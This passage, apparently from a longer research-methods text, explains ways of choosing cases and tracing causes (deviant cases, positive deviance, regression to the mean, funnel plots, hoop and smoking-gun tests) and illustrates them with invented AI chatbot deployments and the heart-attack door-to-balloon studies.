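Most similar cases are alike in every background feature that matters but differ in the suspected cause. A researcher might compare two pharmacies with the same model, the same filter and similar customers, where a pharmacist reviews answers at only one. This requires data on all the features that could affect harm, and exact matches are rare. Seawright and Gerring suggest using the background features to predict each case's level of the suspected cause, then pairing cases with similar predictions but different actual levels. In their country data, Costa Rica and Benin had nearly the same predicted wealth, at 7.63 and 7.58, but actual incomes per person of $5,486 and $1,163. The match was no better than the model behind the prediction, which Seawright and Gerring call a "cartoon model" and which used only the origin of each country's legal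 system and the latitude of its capital. *Beyond Mill* (Seawright 2018) examines whether the assumptions behind statistical matching can justify such comparisons, since leftover differences can cancel out in large matched groups but may not between two deployments.

Researchers who choose "most-different" cases look for deployments that share the suspected cause and the outcome but little else. If a pharmacy chatbot and a coding assistant both have thorough review and little harm, a feature found in only one of them can't be necessary for low harm. But because both have review, the comparison can't show what would happen without it.

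### Pathway, most-likely and least-likely cases

In a pathway case, the suspected cause seems to account for much of the outcome. Researchers can look for such a case by comparing predictions made with and without that cause. Without review rates, the best prediction for all six deployments is the average, 33. Adding the review rate cuts the error for A from 17 to 2.45 and for F from 18 to 6.25, but leaves the error for D at 3. D fits the line about as well as B does, but its review rate is exactly average, so the rate can't explain how D differs from the rest. F is a better case than D for studying how heavy review works. With real data, the researcher would also need to know the other likely causes and include them in both models.

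Researchers need a theory, but no dataset, to choose a most-likely or least-likely case. The idea goes back to the political scientist Harry Eckstein's 1975 work on "crucial" cases. Suppose researchers agree that review works best with an experienced pharmacist, a short queue and a good filter. If review does nothing in a pharmacy with all three (a most-likely case), it probably does little elsewhere. If it prevents many wrong doses in a pharmacy with none of them (a least-likely case), it probably helps in easier conditions too. Both inferences depend on the theory being right about what makes review work well, and a single surprising result may still be due to chance.

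### What the simulations favour

Methodologists have used computer simulations to compare rules for choosing cases. Because the programmer sets the true causal effect, the simulation can show which rule leads a researcher closest to it.

In *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, Seawright (2016) uses statistical modelling and simulation to examine which cases are likely to reveal something that an earlier statistical analysis missed. He finds that deviant cases and cases with extreme values of the suspected cause are the best choices for a broad range of such goals. Typical cases, most-similar cases and cases with extreme outcomes are much less valuable than scholars had thought. In later slides, Seawright rates four of the selection rules by what the researcher hopes to discover.

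| What the researcher hopes to discover | Deviant | Influential | Extreme on the suspected cause | Extreme on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in measuring the outcome | Good | Mixed | Poor | Good |
| Errors in measuring the suspected cause | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| A confounder, which affects both cause and outcome | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Good |
| A step between cause and outcome | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed |

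The six deployments help explain some of these ratings. If staff at E fail to record harmful outputs, the missing harm directly changes E's residual, so a large residual is a good place to look for errors in the outcome. F's 90% is the review rate most likely to be wrong, because a large error can itself produce an extreme value. Confounders are harder to spot from residuals. If firms that review more also buy better models, the fitted line attributes part of the better models' benefit to review, and the residuals no longer contain that part. In that case F, which reviews the most, probably also has one of the better models, so a visit there has a good chance of revealing the confounder.

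In *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, Herron and Quinn (2016) compared nine methods of choosing cases to estimate an average causal effect. They simulated datasets of 10,000 units, in which the cause and the outcome were each either present or absent, and the researcher studied between 1 and 20 units in depth. They assumed that an in-depth study would show exactly what the cause had done in that case. Random, influential and diverse selection generally did best. When the researcher had time for only one or two cases, sampling from the largest cell of a two-by-two table of cause and outcome also worked well.

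Suppose half of 10,000 deployments have human review, and serious incidents occur in 30% of those with review and 50% of those without. The largest cell would be the 3,500 reviewed deployments with no serious incident. Researchers may not be able to tell from a clean record whether review prevented anything, so the assumption of perfect knowledge makes this advice look more useful than it probably is.

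In *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) tested 11 rules for choosing which two cases to compare when researchers already suspect a cause and want to estimate its effect. The estimate is the difference in outcome divided by the difference in the suspected cause, the same calculation that gave erratic answers for pairs of the six deployments. They simulated populations of 20 to 100 cases in which the true effect was 1 and a background factor and random noise also affected the outcome. They drew 1,000 samples for each setting.

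With 100 cases to choose from, one of the best rules was to choose a pair with a large difference in the suspected cause and a small difference in the background factor, which is a form of most similar selection. Its root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large errors extra weight, was 0.36. Using the suspected cause alone gave 0.41. Matching on the background factor alone gave 6.9, choosing the pair with the largest difference in outcome gave 12.8, and choosing at random gave 17.3. Adding the outcome to the first rule raised its error from 0.36 to 1.56.

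Choosing pairs of deployments by outcome gives poor estimates because it tends to select pairs in which noise has widened the difference. Among the six deployments, A and E differ most in harm, and comparing them gives an effect about twice as large as the fitted line does. Comparing A and F, which differ most in review, gives an effect within 10% of the fitted line's.

The error of 17.3 makes random selection look somewhat worse than it is. Two random cases sometimes have almost the same value of the suspected cause, and dividing by that tiny difference produces an absurd estimate. A few such pairs can dominate the result, and another run with the same settings gave an error of 7.3. A sensible researcher would discard a pair of deployments with nearly identical review rates.

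Even the better rules are less accurate under some conditions. For the rule that scored 0.36, the error rose to 0.52 when there were only 20 cases to choose from, to 0.71 when the suspected cause and the background factor had a correlation of 0.9, and to 1.29, which is larger than the effect itself, when the suspected cause varied little across the population. A yes-or-no outcome roughly doubled the errors of the better rules, so researchers comparing deployments should count harmful outputs rather than record only whether there were any.

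Most of the disagreement between the three studies comes from their different goals. A researcher who suspects that human review reduces harm wants two deployments that differ in review and little else, because other differences would distort the estimate. But for a researcher trying to discover what else reduces harm, such a pair holds constant some of the features worth studying. Plümper and colleagues say their results should not guide research meant to generate ideas. They also see no conflict with Herron and Quinn over random selection, agreeing that it can work with more cases. The number needed depends on how much the cases vary and how strong the effect is.

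### The argument for choosing at random

In a 2008 handbook chapter, James Fearon and David Laitin, who study civil wars, made a different case for random selection, arguing that it guards against the researcher's own bias. Researchers who choose their own cases may pick ones that they know well or that suit their theory, and then find the theory confirmed. A random draw takes away that choice and leads them to cases they might never have considered. Researchers can also stratify the draw, sampling separately from, say, reviewed and unreviewed deployments, so that chance cannot leave out a whole group.

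Seawright (2016), in *Case Selection after Regression*, prefers deliberate selection by a fixed rule, which leaves less to the scholar's judgement. A researcher who commits in advance to studying the deployment with the largest residual gives up most of her freedom to choose, though she could still adjust the model until it selected the deployment she wanted. Humphreys and Jacobs, in *Case Selection*, a chapter of a textbook on causal models, add that a random strategy performs like a weighted average of the strategies it mixes. It cannot beat the best of them, but it protects a researcher who doesn't know which is best.

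A stratified random draw seems a sensible default for a study of ten or twenty cases, especially when the person choosing has a stake in the result, such as a developer picking which of its own deployments to show an auditor. If the study covers only two or three cases, a random draw is so likely to be unrepresentative that choosing by a rule fixed in advance is usually better.

### Choosing a case to study a mechanism

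Derek Beach and Rasmus Brun Pedersen, who write about process tracing, argue that researchers can trace a mechanism only where they have reason to think it operated. The case should have the cause, the outcome and the conditions under which the cause should lead to the outcome. A researcher studying human review would therefore choose a deployment with plenty of review and little harm. A would be a poor choice, however well it fits the line, because it had hardly any review and a lot of harm. A deployment with plenty of review and a lot of harm becomes useful later, once the researcher knows how the process works and wants to find where it failed.

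An outlier may be just as typical in this sense as a case close to the fitted line. *Taking causal heterogeneity seriously* (2021) recommends "reinforcing" outliers, whose outcomes are stronger than the model predicts, for testing a mechanism already proposed. E is one, because it has even less harm than its review rate suggests. If review works by catching confident but wrong answers, signs of this are more likely to turn up in E than in C, where the effect may be too weak to notice. Researchers without a hypothesis run a greater risk of a false positive in E, since they may mistake something peculiar to E for the general mechanism. The article also favours paired comparisons. D would pair well with E, because its review rate is only 10 points lower but it has three times as much harm.

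Humphreys and Jacobs doubt that any general rule will hold. One of their abstract examples can be adapted to human review. Suppose that where users ask hard questions, unreviewed deployments always cause harm and reviewed ones are safe 90% of the time. Where users ask easy questions, unreviewed deployments are always safe, but reviewers interfere and make half of the reviewed ones unsafe. At an unreviewed deployment, the researcher can tell from the result how hard the questions are, so she would learn nothing more by visiting to check. At a reviewed deployment, she has to find out how hard the questions are before she can say whether review made the difference. Under other assumptions, she can learn only from the unreviewed deployments.

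Humphreys and Jacobs propose working out the value of studying each candidate case before collecting evidence. The researcher lists what she might find in each case, estimates how likely each finding is, and calculates how uncertain she would still be afterwards. She then picks the cases with the lowest expected uncertainty.

In Humphreys and Jacobs's worked example, a researcher knows the cause and outcome in six cases, four of which fit a positive relationship, and can check an intermediate step in two of them. The expected variance in her estimate of the average effect is 0.0151 if she picks one case with both cause and outcome and one with neither. It is 0.0156 if she picks two cases with both, as Beach and Pedersen would prefer, and 0.0173 if she picks the two that don't fit. These differences are small, and the figures assume that the cause never prevents the intermediate step and the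 step never prevents the outcome. When Humphreys and Jacobs drop that assumption and start with no view about the direction of either effect, the researcher learns nothing from checking the step in any one case, because she cannot tell whether finding it supports the theory or undermines it.

### Convenience and access

Researchers often choose cases for practical reasons. Seawright and Gerring observed that time, money, expertise and access still mainly determine which cases scholars choose, and that a case's prominence in the literature sometimes plays a part. This is an informed judgement, as they gave no count. They consider these reasons legitimate, but don't think they make a case better evidence. Koivu and Hinze (2017), in *Cases of Convenience?*, also describe a gap between theory and practice in case selection. Their *Coding Rubric* lists 19 ways to select a case, plus a residual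 category. Convenience is not among the 19, perhaps because authors seldom give it as their reason.

Careful plans for choosing cases can also fail once fieldwork begins. Schwartz, in *Embracing the Crisis of Research Design*, calls this an "all-too-frequent problem" for field researchers. She suggests, among other responses, rethinking what counts as a case when fieldwork changes the researcher's understanding of the population. For example, someone who set out to compare pharmacies might discover that a single contractor reviews answers for all of them, and the contractor may then be the better case to study.

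Access is especially difficult for outsiders who study AI systems, because operators decide who can read their logs. An operator that is proud of its reviewers is probably more willing to let a researcher in. Seawright and Gerring advise researchers who choose a case for practical reasons to work out afterwards how it compares with the rest of the population. If F is the only deployment that grants access, the researcher can still ask the other five for their review rates and their counts of harmful outputs. With those ten numbers, she would find that F has by far the most review and that a straight line relating review rates to harmful outputs fits F poorly.

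## Do the best and worst performers reveal what makes a safety measure work?

Deployment E had fewer than half the harmful outputs that its review rate predicted, and a researcher who visited might get a good idea of why. In an outlier study, researchers try to find such explanations systematically. They choose an outcome they trust and rank many sites on it, adjusting for the difficulty of each site's work. They check that the same sites stay near the top or bottom in a later period. Then they study some of the best and worst in depth, without telling the interviewers which is which, and form hypotheses about what separates them. Finally, they test those hypotheses on a larger sample of sites that they didn't use to form them.

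The best-documented attempt at the whole sequence concerns heart attack treatment in American hospitals. It identified practices associated with faster treatment, but the in-hospital death rate barely changed as treatment sped up across the country.

### Positive deviance and the Success Case Method

Positive deviance starts from the assumption that somebody in a community has already solved the problem. *Research in action* (Bradley, Curry and colleagues, 2009) describes its use in Vietnamese villages where many children were malnourished. Researchers looked for mothers whose children were thriving anyway and found that they cooked with tiny shrimps and crabs from the rice paddies, which their neighbours thought unsuitable for young children. A randomised trial then showed that children fed this way became healthier.

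Bradley and colleagues adapted the approach to organisations in four steps. Researchers find organisations that consistently perform exceptionally well, study them in depth to generate hypotheses, test the hypotheses statistically in a larger, more representative sample, and work with potential adopters to spread what they have learned. Baxter, Kellar and colleagues (2014), in *How is the positive deviance approach applied within healthcare organizations?*, note that the quality of such studies varies. Some report only the first two steps. *Characteristics and Practices of High-Performing Centers in Organ Donor Identification and Referral* covers interviews at three successful centres and leaves the testing to a later national project, so the practices it describes remain hypotheses until that project has results.

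The evaluator Robert Brinkerhoff designed the Success Case Method for corporate training programmes, and it is usually used to study individual people. BetterEvaluation's *Success case method* lists five steps: plan the study, define what success would look like, survey participants to find the best and worst cases, interview and document the successes, and report the findings. The steps don't include a statistical test on new cases, so the method is quicker than positive deviance but gives weaker evidence about causes.

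Comparing the best and worst performers can still reveal simple explanations that an average would hide. Brinkerhoff's *The Success Case Method* describes a computer company that trained technicians on a simulator. Many never used the training with a customer. Comparing them with the successful technicians showed that managers had sent people whose customers didn't have the equipment the simulator covered.

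Brinkerhoff requires evidence for each success story that would "stand up in court". According to the Global Family Research Project's *The Success Case Method*, a review of his book, this confirmation separates the method from a collection of anecdotes. One of his stories is about Anne, a financial adviser who ranked last in her region before she took a course in emotional intelligence. Eight months after the course, the assets she managed had grown from under $250,000 to more than $1.6 million, and she ranked second. When an executive scoffed, Brinkerhoff replied that anyone who rejected the story had to believe that Anne, her manager, her colleagues and the trainer were all lying, and that the company's records were false.

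The records address the suspicion that Anne made it up, but they cannot show that the course caused her success. Someone who ranks last has probably had bad luck as well as other difficulties, and will tend to do better next time with or without a course. A sixfold rise seems too large for luck alone, but hers was the most dramatic result among many advisers, and the most dramatic result in a large group usually owes something to luck.

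Finding genuine successes can also be difficult. BetterEvaluation's *Lessons from a trial of the Success Case Method* describes a training project for government staff in several countries. The evaluators interviewed three people whose survey answers had marked them as successes, but only one met the project's definition of success. Participants tended to report what they had done instead of what resulted from it. Many of the supervisors, who were supposed to verify the claims, did not reply, and others seemed reluctant to say anything negative. The evaluators could not identify any unsuccessful cases. A survey asking chatbot operators how well their filters worked would probably have the same problems, so researchers should rank deployments by counts of harm wherever they can get them.

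### Ranking sites fairly

The choice of outcome can change which sites look exceptional. *Relationship Between In-Hospital Adverse Events and Hospital Performance on 30-Day All-cause Mortality* compares 3,108 American hospitals on two measures for patients with heart failure: how many died within 30 days and how many had to return to hospital. The correlation between the two rates was 0.025, so neither is much use for predicting the other. Only 252 hospitals were in the best quarter on both measures, and about 194 would be expected there if the two were unrelated. A chatbot filter ranked only by the share of harmful requests it misses could come first by refusing nearly everything, so researchers should also check how many harmless requests each deployment turns away.

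Deployments also differ in how hard their requests are to filter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that filters on average miss 1% of crude harmful requests and 6% of carefully disguised ones. Deployment P receives 900 crude requests and 100 disguised ones, so an average filter would miss 9 + 6 = 15 of them. Deployment Q receives 500 of each, so an average filter would miss 5 + 30 = 35. If P misses 18 and Q misses 28, P has fewer misses, but it missed 20% more than an average filter would on the same mix of requests, while Q missed 20% fewer. Q is therefore the better one to study for ideas.

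This adjustment only corrects for recorded differences. *Partners at Care Transitions*, a study of teams that sent older patients home from hospital safely, ranked hospital teams using data already standardised for age, sex and diagnosis. The researchers warn that hospitals still differed in how they coded cases and in local services such as rehabilitation beds. The hospital data were also a year old, and in that time a chatbot's operator may change both the model and the filter.

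### How luck produces outliers

Even a fair ranking of equally good sites will have a top and a bottom. Suppose 200 identical deployments each handle 1,000 harmful requests, and each filter has a 2% chance of missing each request. The average deployment will miss 20. By chance alone, the best will typically miss about 9 and the worst about 33. A researcher who visited those two would find differences between them, as there are between any two workplaces, and could easily mistake one of those differences for the reason one filter missed nearly four times as many requests as the other.

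The best and worst deployments would also move back towards the average in the next period, an effect called regression to the mean. If the operator of the worst deployment bought a new filter that was no better than the old one, the deployment's misses would still probably fall from 33 to about 20. The operator might well conclude that the new filter had cut misses by 40%.

Real deployments usually differ both in quality and in luck, and researchers can estimate how much of a gap is real:

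expected true deviation = observed deviation × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true miss rates across deployments, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation that chance adds to each observed rate. With an average miss rate of 2% and 1,000 requests, σ is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.443 percentage points. If τ is 0.3 points, the fraction is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.196), or 0.31. A deployment that missed 0.8% of requests, 1.2 points below the average, is probably about 0.4 points better than average, with an expected true rate of 1.6%.

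Researchers can estimate τ from the spread of the observed rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of 0.535 points, their variance is about 0.286. Subtracting the 0.196 that chance contributes leaves 0.09, and the square root of that gives an estimate for τ of 0.3 points. If the observed variance is no larger than chance would produce, the data provide no evidence that the best and worst deployments differ. The correction assumes that true rates follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, so it may shrink a deployment's estimated rate too far if that deployment really is unlike all the others.

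A funnel plot graphs the same problem. Each deployment is a point, with the number of requests it handled on the horizontal axis and its miss rate on the vertical axis. Two curved lines, called limits, mark how far chance could plausibly push a deployment from the average. They are far apart on the left, where deployments handled few requests, and close together on the right. The table uses limits of three standard deviations and keeps the average at 2% and τ at 0.3 points.

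| Harmful requests handled | Miss rates within the limits | Share of a gap likely to be real | Expected true gap when the observed gap is 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% to 4.7% | 10% | 0.1 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7% to 3.3% | 31% | 0.4 points |
| 4,000 | 1.3% to 2.7% | 65% | 0.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 82% | 1.0 points |

Small deployments tend to fill both ends of a simple ranking. About 13% of those that handled only 100 harmful requests would have a perfect record by luck. The limits on a funnel plot reduce this problem but still produce some false alarms. With 200 identical deployments of 1,000 requests each, at least one would fall outside the three-standard-deviation limits about 40% of the time, and about 11 would fall outside the narrower 95% limits on average.

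The simplest way to check whether luck explains the ranking is to repeat the measurement. If 200 deployments were identical, only about 2 of the 20 best in one period would be among the 20 best in the next. If 10 stayed in the top 20, something other than luck would be keeping them there. It might not be the safety measure, since easy requests and careless record-keeping can also persist from one period to the next.

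### Studying the extremes

Interviewers who know that a site is one of the best tend to look for reasons to admire it. They may describe the same behaviour as "decisive" in a manager at a successful site and "overbearing" in one at a failing site. *Aligning the planets* (Deaton, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) drew on a study of British hospitals that guarded against this bias. The sample included four hospitals from the best third in the country on deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, four from the worst third, and two more used to pilot the fieldwork. Nobody on the research team saw the death rates until they had finished the analysis, and the hospitals did not know where they ranked.

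A researcher spent two weeks in each hospital, a total of 732 hours, following patients and watching staff. This kind of observation can uncover problems that a ranking would miss. Specialist nurses often had to fill in the forms for the national audit that supplied the death rates. One nurse described spending two hours on three forms and having only half an hour left for a patient.

Blinding would be harder at an AI company, where staff usually know about their own incidents and may mention them. Researchers could have one person conduct the interviews, a second remove any references to results, and a third then code the transcripts.

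Visiting only the best sites creates another problem, because they may share habits with other sites. Suppose 90% of sites hold a weekly safety meeting that has no effect. A researcher who visits 11 excellent sites has almost a one-in-three chance of finding the meeting at all of them, and could wrongly credit it for their success. Visiting a few poor performers would probably show that they hold it too. *The use of positive deviance approach to improve health service delivery*, a review of health care studies, also recommends looking at low performers to see what sets the good ones apart.

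Differences between the best and worst performers can still be due to chance. *A multisite exploration of the association between critical care implementation factors* covers 17 American hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, nine from the quarter with the lowest adjusted death rates in intensive care and eight from the quarter with the highest. Its researchers interviewed 31 clinical leaders and rated each hospital on 14 factors, such as how engaged its leaders were. Six factors differed noticeably between the two groups, and three of those differences were statistically significant. If no factor mattered, 14 tests at the 5% level would produce 0.7 significant results on average, so three is more than chance would usually produce. But the researchers compared only the hospitals where they had done the interviews, so the three factors would need to be tested in a new set of hospitals to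 show whether they predict survival elsewhere.

### Faster treatment for heart attacks

In some heart attacks, a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart. Doctors can often reopen the artery by inflating a tiny balloon inside it, and American guidelines recommend doing so within 90 minutes of the patient's arrival. In 2004 and 2005, hospitals met this target for fewer than half their patients. Bradley and colleagues used positive deviance to find out how some hospitals met the target.

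The team began with a national registry of heart attack patients and found about 35 hospitals where the median "door-to-balloon" time over the previous 50 cases was 90 minutes or less. From these they chose the hospitals that had improved most over four years, and they stopped adding sites after 11, when further visits produced no new ideas. Ranking by improvement can mislead, because a hospital whose first figure was slow by chance will seem to have improved. The team interviewed 122 people, from cardiologists to ambulance crews. They visited no slow hospitals, so at that stage they could not tell which practices were unique to the fast ones.

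A 2006 survey filled this gap. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, the researchers sent it to 500 hospitals chosen at random from 818, and 73% responded, which gives the 365 hospitals in the analysis. Bradley and colleagues compared the hospitals' answers with their door-to-balloon times and found that five practices were associated with significantly faster treatment.

| Practice | Estimated time saved |
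|---|---|
| Catheter staff are expected to arrive within 20 to 30 minutes of the call | 16 minutes |
| The hospital calls the team while the patient is still in the ambulance, using a heart tracing taken on the way | 15 minutes |
| One phone call summons the whole team | 14 minutes |
| Staff get immediate feedback on their times | 9 minutes |
| Emergency doctors call the team without waiting for a cardiologist | 8 minutes |

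These findings are associations, and usually one person answered for each hospital. A well-run hospital might adopt the single phone call and also be faster for other reasons. But most of the practices shorten treatment in an obvious way, and the survey included hospitals of all speeds, so the findings are much stronger than the interviews alone could have provided.

The researchers then worked with the American College of Cardiology, the main professional body for US heart specialists, on a campaign to spread the practices. About 1,000 of the 1,400 hospitals that performed the procedure signed up. By 2008, about 75% of patients received treatment within 90 minutes. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that around the same time the government had begun to publish hospitals' results and offer modest payments for meeting targets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the campaign.

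Menees and colleagues then checked whether fewer patients were dying. The American College of Cardiology's *NCDR Study Shows D2B Times for STEMI Have Improved* (2013) summarises their results for 96,738 patients at 515 hospitals. Between the year to June 2006 and the year to June 2009, the median door-to-balloon time fell from 83 minutes to 67. In-hospital mortality went from 4.8% to 4.7%, or from 5.0% to 4.7% after adjustment for how ill the patients were, and neither change in mortality was statistically significant.

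Menees and colleagues favour the explanation that door-to-balloon time is only part of the time the heart goes without blood. If a patient takes two hours to reach hospital, cutting door-to-balloon time from 83 minutes to 67 shortens the total by only 8%. *The Irreversible March of Time*, a later review, calls the result a "door-to-balloon paradox" and gives much the same explanation, although it holds that shorter times clearly benefit individual patients.

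The patients may also have changed. In an invented example, faster treatment cuts the death rate among ordinary patients from 4.8% to 4.2%, but hospitals also start treating more difficult cases, which make up a tenth of the total and have a death rate of 9%. The overall death rate is then 4.7%, so the national figures show almost none of the benefit. Adjusting for how ill patients were corrects this only if the records show which cases were difficult.

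The study may also have missed a modest benefit. If the 96,738 patients were spread evenly over the four years, the unadjusted figures are compatible with a fall in the death rate of up to about half a percentage point, which would mean roughly one death in ten prevented. The president of the American College of Cardiology responded that survival was never the only goal, because faster treatment also saves heart muscle and so improves recovery. The college was not neutral, since it had helped to run the campaign, but death rates alone cannot show whether patients recovered better.

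Speed may therefore still have mattered. But ranking hospitals on speed shows researchers what makes hospitals fast, and they need separate evidence that speed saves lives. *Strategies to reduce hospital 30-day risk-standardized mortality rates* (Bradley, Sipsma and colleagues, 2014), by some of the same researchers, instead examines strategies and features of hospital culture linked to deaths within 30 days. Many other researchers have ranked hospitals on measures that don't directly capture patients' health. *High performing hospitals*, a review of studies of top hospitals, counts six studies that used process measures such as door-to-balloon time and eight that used outcomes such as death rates.

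The invented pharmacy could make the same mistake with the time its pharmacist takes to read a flagged answer. Suppose 100 wrong doses reach customers in a year, 20 because she was too slow and 80 because the filter never flagged the answer. If the managers copied the fastest pharmacies, they might halve her delays and the wrong doses those delays cause. The yearly total would then fall only from 100 to 90.

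### What a study of AI deployments would need

Bradley and colleagues say that positive deviance works when there is a widely accepted measure of performance, when sites vary widely, when the best sites are willing to explain what they do, and when researchers can test the resulting ideas on a larger sample. To meet the first condition, operators of AI safety measures would have to agree on what counts as a harmful request and what counts as a miss. They would also need to record how many harmful requests arrived, how many got through, the type of each request, and the version of the model and filter. As at the pharmacy, someone independent should also check some unflagged answers, because otherwise the operators who search hardest for their own misses will look the worst.

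Too little variation could be a problem if many operators buy the same model with the same filter. A study of two hundred such deployments could show how any differences in users and staff affect safety, but researchers could learn little from it about the filter's design, which would be the same in every deployment.

The final test needs many deployments. If a practice such as rotating reviewers every hour has a correlation of 0.3 with the true miss rate, a study that measures miss rates perfectly needs about 85 deployments to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Random variation in the observed rates makes the correlation harder to detect. With the same spread of true rates as before, the study needs about 275 deployments if each has 1,000 harmful requests, or just over 100 if each has 10,000.

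Openness may be the hardest condition to meet. Bradley and colleagues expect little from the approach in industries that treat good practice as a trade secret. AI operators have another reason to stay silent, because a detailed account of how a filter catches people can help others avoid it. An independent body could collect the data in confidence and publish only practices that are safe to share. This might work for the many firms that run customer-service chatbots. But too few companies develop the most capable models for a statistical test of what separates the best from the worst, so researchers would have to check their hypotheses by tracing causes inside each company.

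## How does process tracing test an explanation of a success or failure?

When there are too few developers for a statistical test, researchers can still use process tracing to work out what happened inside one of them. The method tests rival explanations of an outcome against evidence about the steps that led to it. Collier (2011) defines it in *Understanding Process Tracing* as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" that researchers select in light of their questions and hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more probable under one explanation than under another.

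Suppose wrong doses at the invented pharmacy fall from eight a month to two after a pharmacist starts reviewing flagged answers. In the same month, the developer releases a new model. The managers credit the pharmacist, but the developer credits the new model.

A researcher first states the explanations so that only one can be true. The pharmacist and the new model may both have helped, so the researcher asks which caused most of the fall. Then she writes out the steps each explanation implies. If the pharmacist's review caused most of the fall, the new model must still have drafted dangerous answers, the filter must have flagged them, and the pharmacist must have corrected them before customers saw them. If the new model caused most of the fall, dangerous answers must have become rare in the drafts themselves, before the pharmacist reviewed them.

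Next, the researcher lists the traces that each step should leave, such as saved drafts, edit records and the times when the pharmacist opened each answer. Before looking for them, she estimates how likely she would be to find each trace if each explanation were true. She then updates her belief in each explanation based on which traces she found and which she didn't.

Collier stresses that process tracing depends on careful description, because a researcher can't analyse a change without good snapshots of the situation at several moments. At the pharmacy, she would need to count dangerous drafts before and after the new model arrived, rather than rely on a general impression that the answers had improved.

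### The four tests

Political scientists often evaluate evidence using four tests, which Collier adapts from work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett. The tests differ in whether the absence of the evidence is enough to reject an explanation, and whether its presence is enough to confirm it.

Passing a straw-in-the-wind test is neither necessary nor sufficient for accepting an explanation. If the pharmacist remembers correcting a lot of doses, that slightly supports the explanation that the review was responsible for the result, but she might remember it that way even if the review wasn't responsible.

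A hoop test is one that an explanation has to pass. If the review was the main cause of the result, the log should show that the pharmacist opened most of the flagged answers. If she didn't, the explanation is much less likely. If she did, the explanation is still possible but not confirmed, because she could have opened every answer and found nothing to correct.

A smoking gun strongly supports an explanation, but its absence only slightly weakens the explanation. Suppose the pharmacy deletes most drafts after a day. A few surviving drafts in which the new model gave dangerous doses and the pharmacist corrected them would be strong evidence for the review as the explanation. Finding none would prove little, since the pharmacy would probably have deleted any such drafts.

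A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. The researcher could ask the old and new models the same thousand customer questions. If both give the same number of dangerous answers, the new model can't explain the fall. If the new model gives hardly any, the review can't explain much of it. BetterEvaluation warns that evaluators rarely have evidence this strong. It may be available more often for software than for social programmes, if the developer has kept the old version.

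Collier calls these distinctions a useful heuristic and advises against applying them rigidly, because the same evidence can be a different kind of test under different assumptions. If the pharmacy kept every draft, for example, the researcher would expect to find many corrected ones, and finding none would almost rule out the review as the explanation.

### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far each finding should move a belief. In its odds form, the rule is:

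odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the same measure used earlier to judge clean safety records. Someone who thinks the two explanations equally likely starts with odds of 1. The probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus 1.

In the hoop test, suppose the log has a 0.95 probability of showing that the pharmacist opened most flagged answers if the review caused the success, and a 0.50 probability if the model did. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9, so passing the test raises the probability that the review caused the success from 50% to 1.9 / 2.9, or 66%. If the log shows that she left most of them unopened, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.50, or 0.1, and the probability falls from 50% to 9%.

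For the smoking-gun test, suppose the probability of finding corrected drafts is 0.30 if the explanation is true and 0.03 if it is false. Finding them gives a ratio of 10 and raises belief in the explanation from 50% to 91%. Finding none gives a ratio of 0.70 / 0.97, or 0.72, and lowers belief only to 42%. The table adds the other two tests. All the probabilities are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

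| Test | Probability if the review did most of the work | Probability if the model did | Belief in the review if found | Belief in the review if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% | 44% |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 97% | 5% |

The 9% that remains after a failed hoop test allows for the possibility that the log is wrong. Political scientists define the tests more strictly, so that failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation. But logs have gaps and witnesses make mistakes, so a researcher can seldom set a probability at exactly 0 or 1.

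### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

A researcher can multiply the likelihood ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent of one another under each explanation. Suppose three documents credit the pharmacist: her shift notes, the manager's monthly report and a slide for the board. Each document alone is three times as likely if the review was responsible for the success. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which raises belief in that explanation from 50% to 96%. But if the manager copied the notes and someone else copied the report onto the slide, the second and third documents add no evidence, so the correct ratio is 3 and belief rises only to 75%. When clues partly depend on each other, the researcher has to estimate how likely the second is under each explanation, given the first.

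She may also have left out the true explanation. Perhaps the pharmacy introduced a longer complaints form that month, so customers stopped reporting wrong doses. The new model would still have produced dangerous drafts and the pharmacist would still have corrected some, so the smoking gun might be just as likely under this explanation as under the review, at 0.30. If all three explanations start out equally likely, then after she finds the drafts the probability is 48% for the review, 48% for the complaints form and 5% for the new model. The drafts are still ten times as likely under the review as under the new model, but the 91% was right only if there were no other possible explanations.

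Choosing the probabilities after seeing the evidence is also risky. Once the researcher has seen the corrected drafts, she can easily decide that they would have been very surprising under the rival explanation and give them a probability of 0.03. If she would have said 0.15 before the search, the ratio is 2 and her belief should be 67%.

A researcher makes a similar error if she searches for many traces and reports only the one she found. Suppose she looks for 20 independent traces, each with a probability of 0.30 under her explanation and 0.03 under the rival. Even if the rival is true, she has a 46% chance of finding at least one. If her explanation is true, she should find about six. Finding exactly one therefore favours the rival by about 49 to 1, although that trace, reported alone, would look like a smoking gun. Researchers can reduce both problems by writing down their probabilities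 before they search and recording the searches that failed.

### Do the numbers add rigour?

In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) want researchers to state their probabilities openly, and give step-by-step guidelines for doing so. They treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so it can apply to an event that happened only once. In an appendix, they rework Fairfield's 2013 study of how governments tax economic elites in unequal democracies, replacing the four tests it used with explicit Bayesian analysis.

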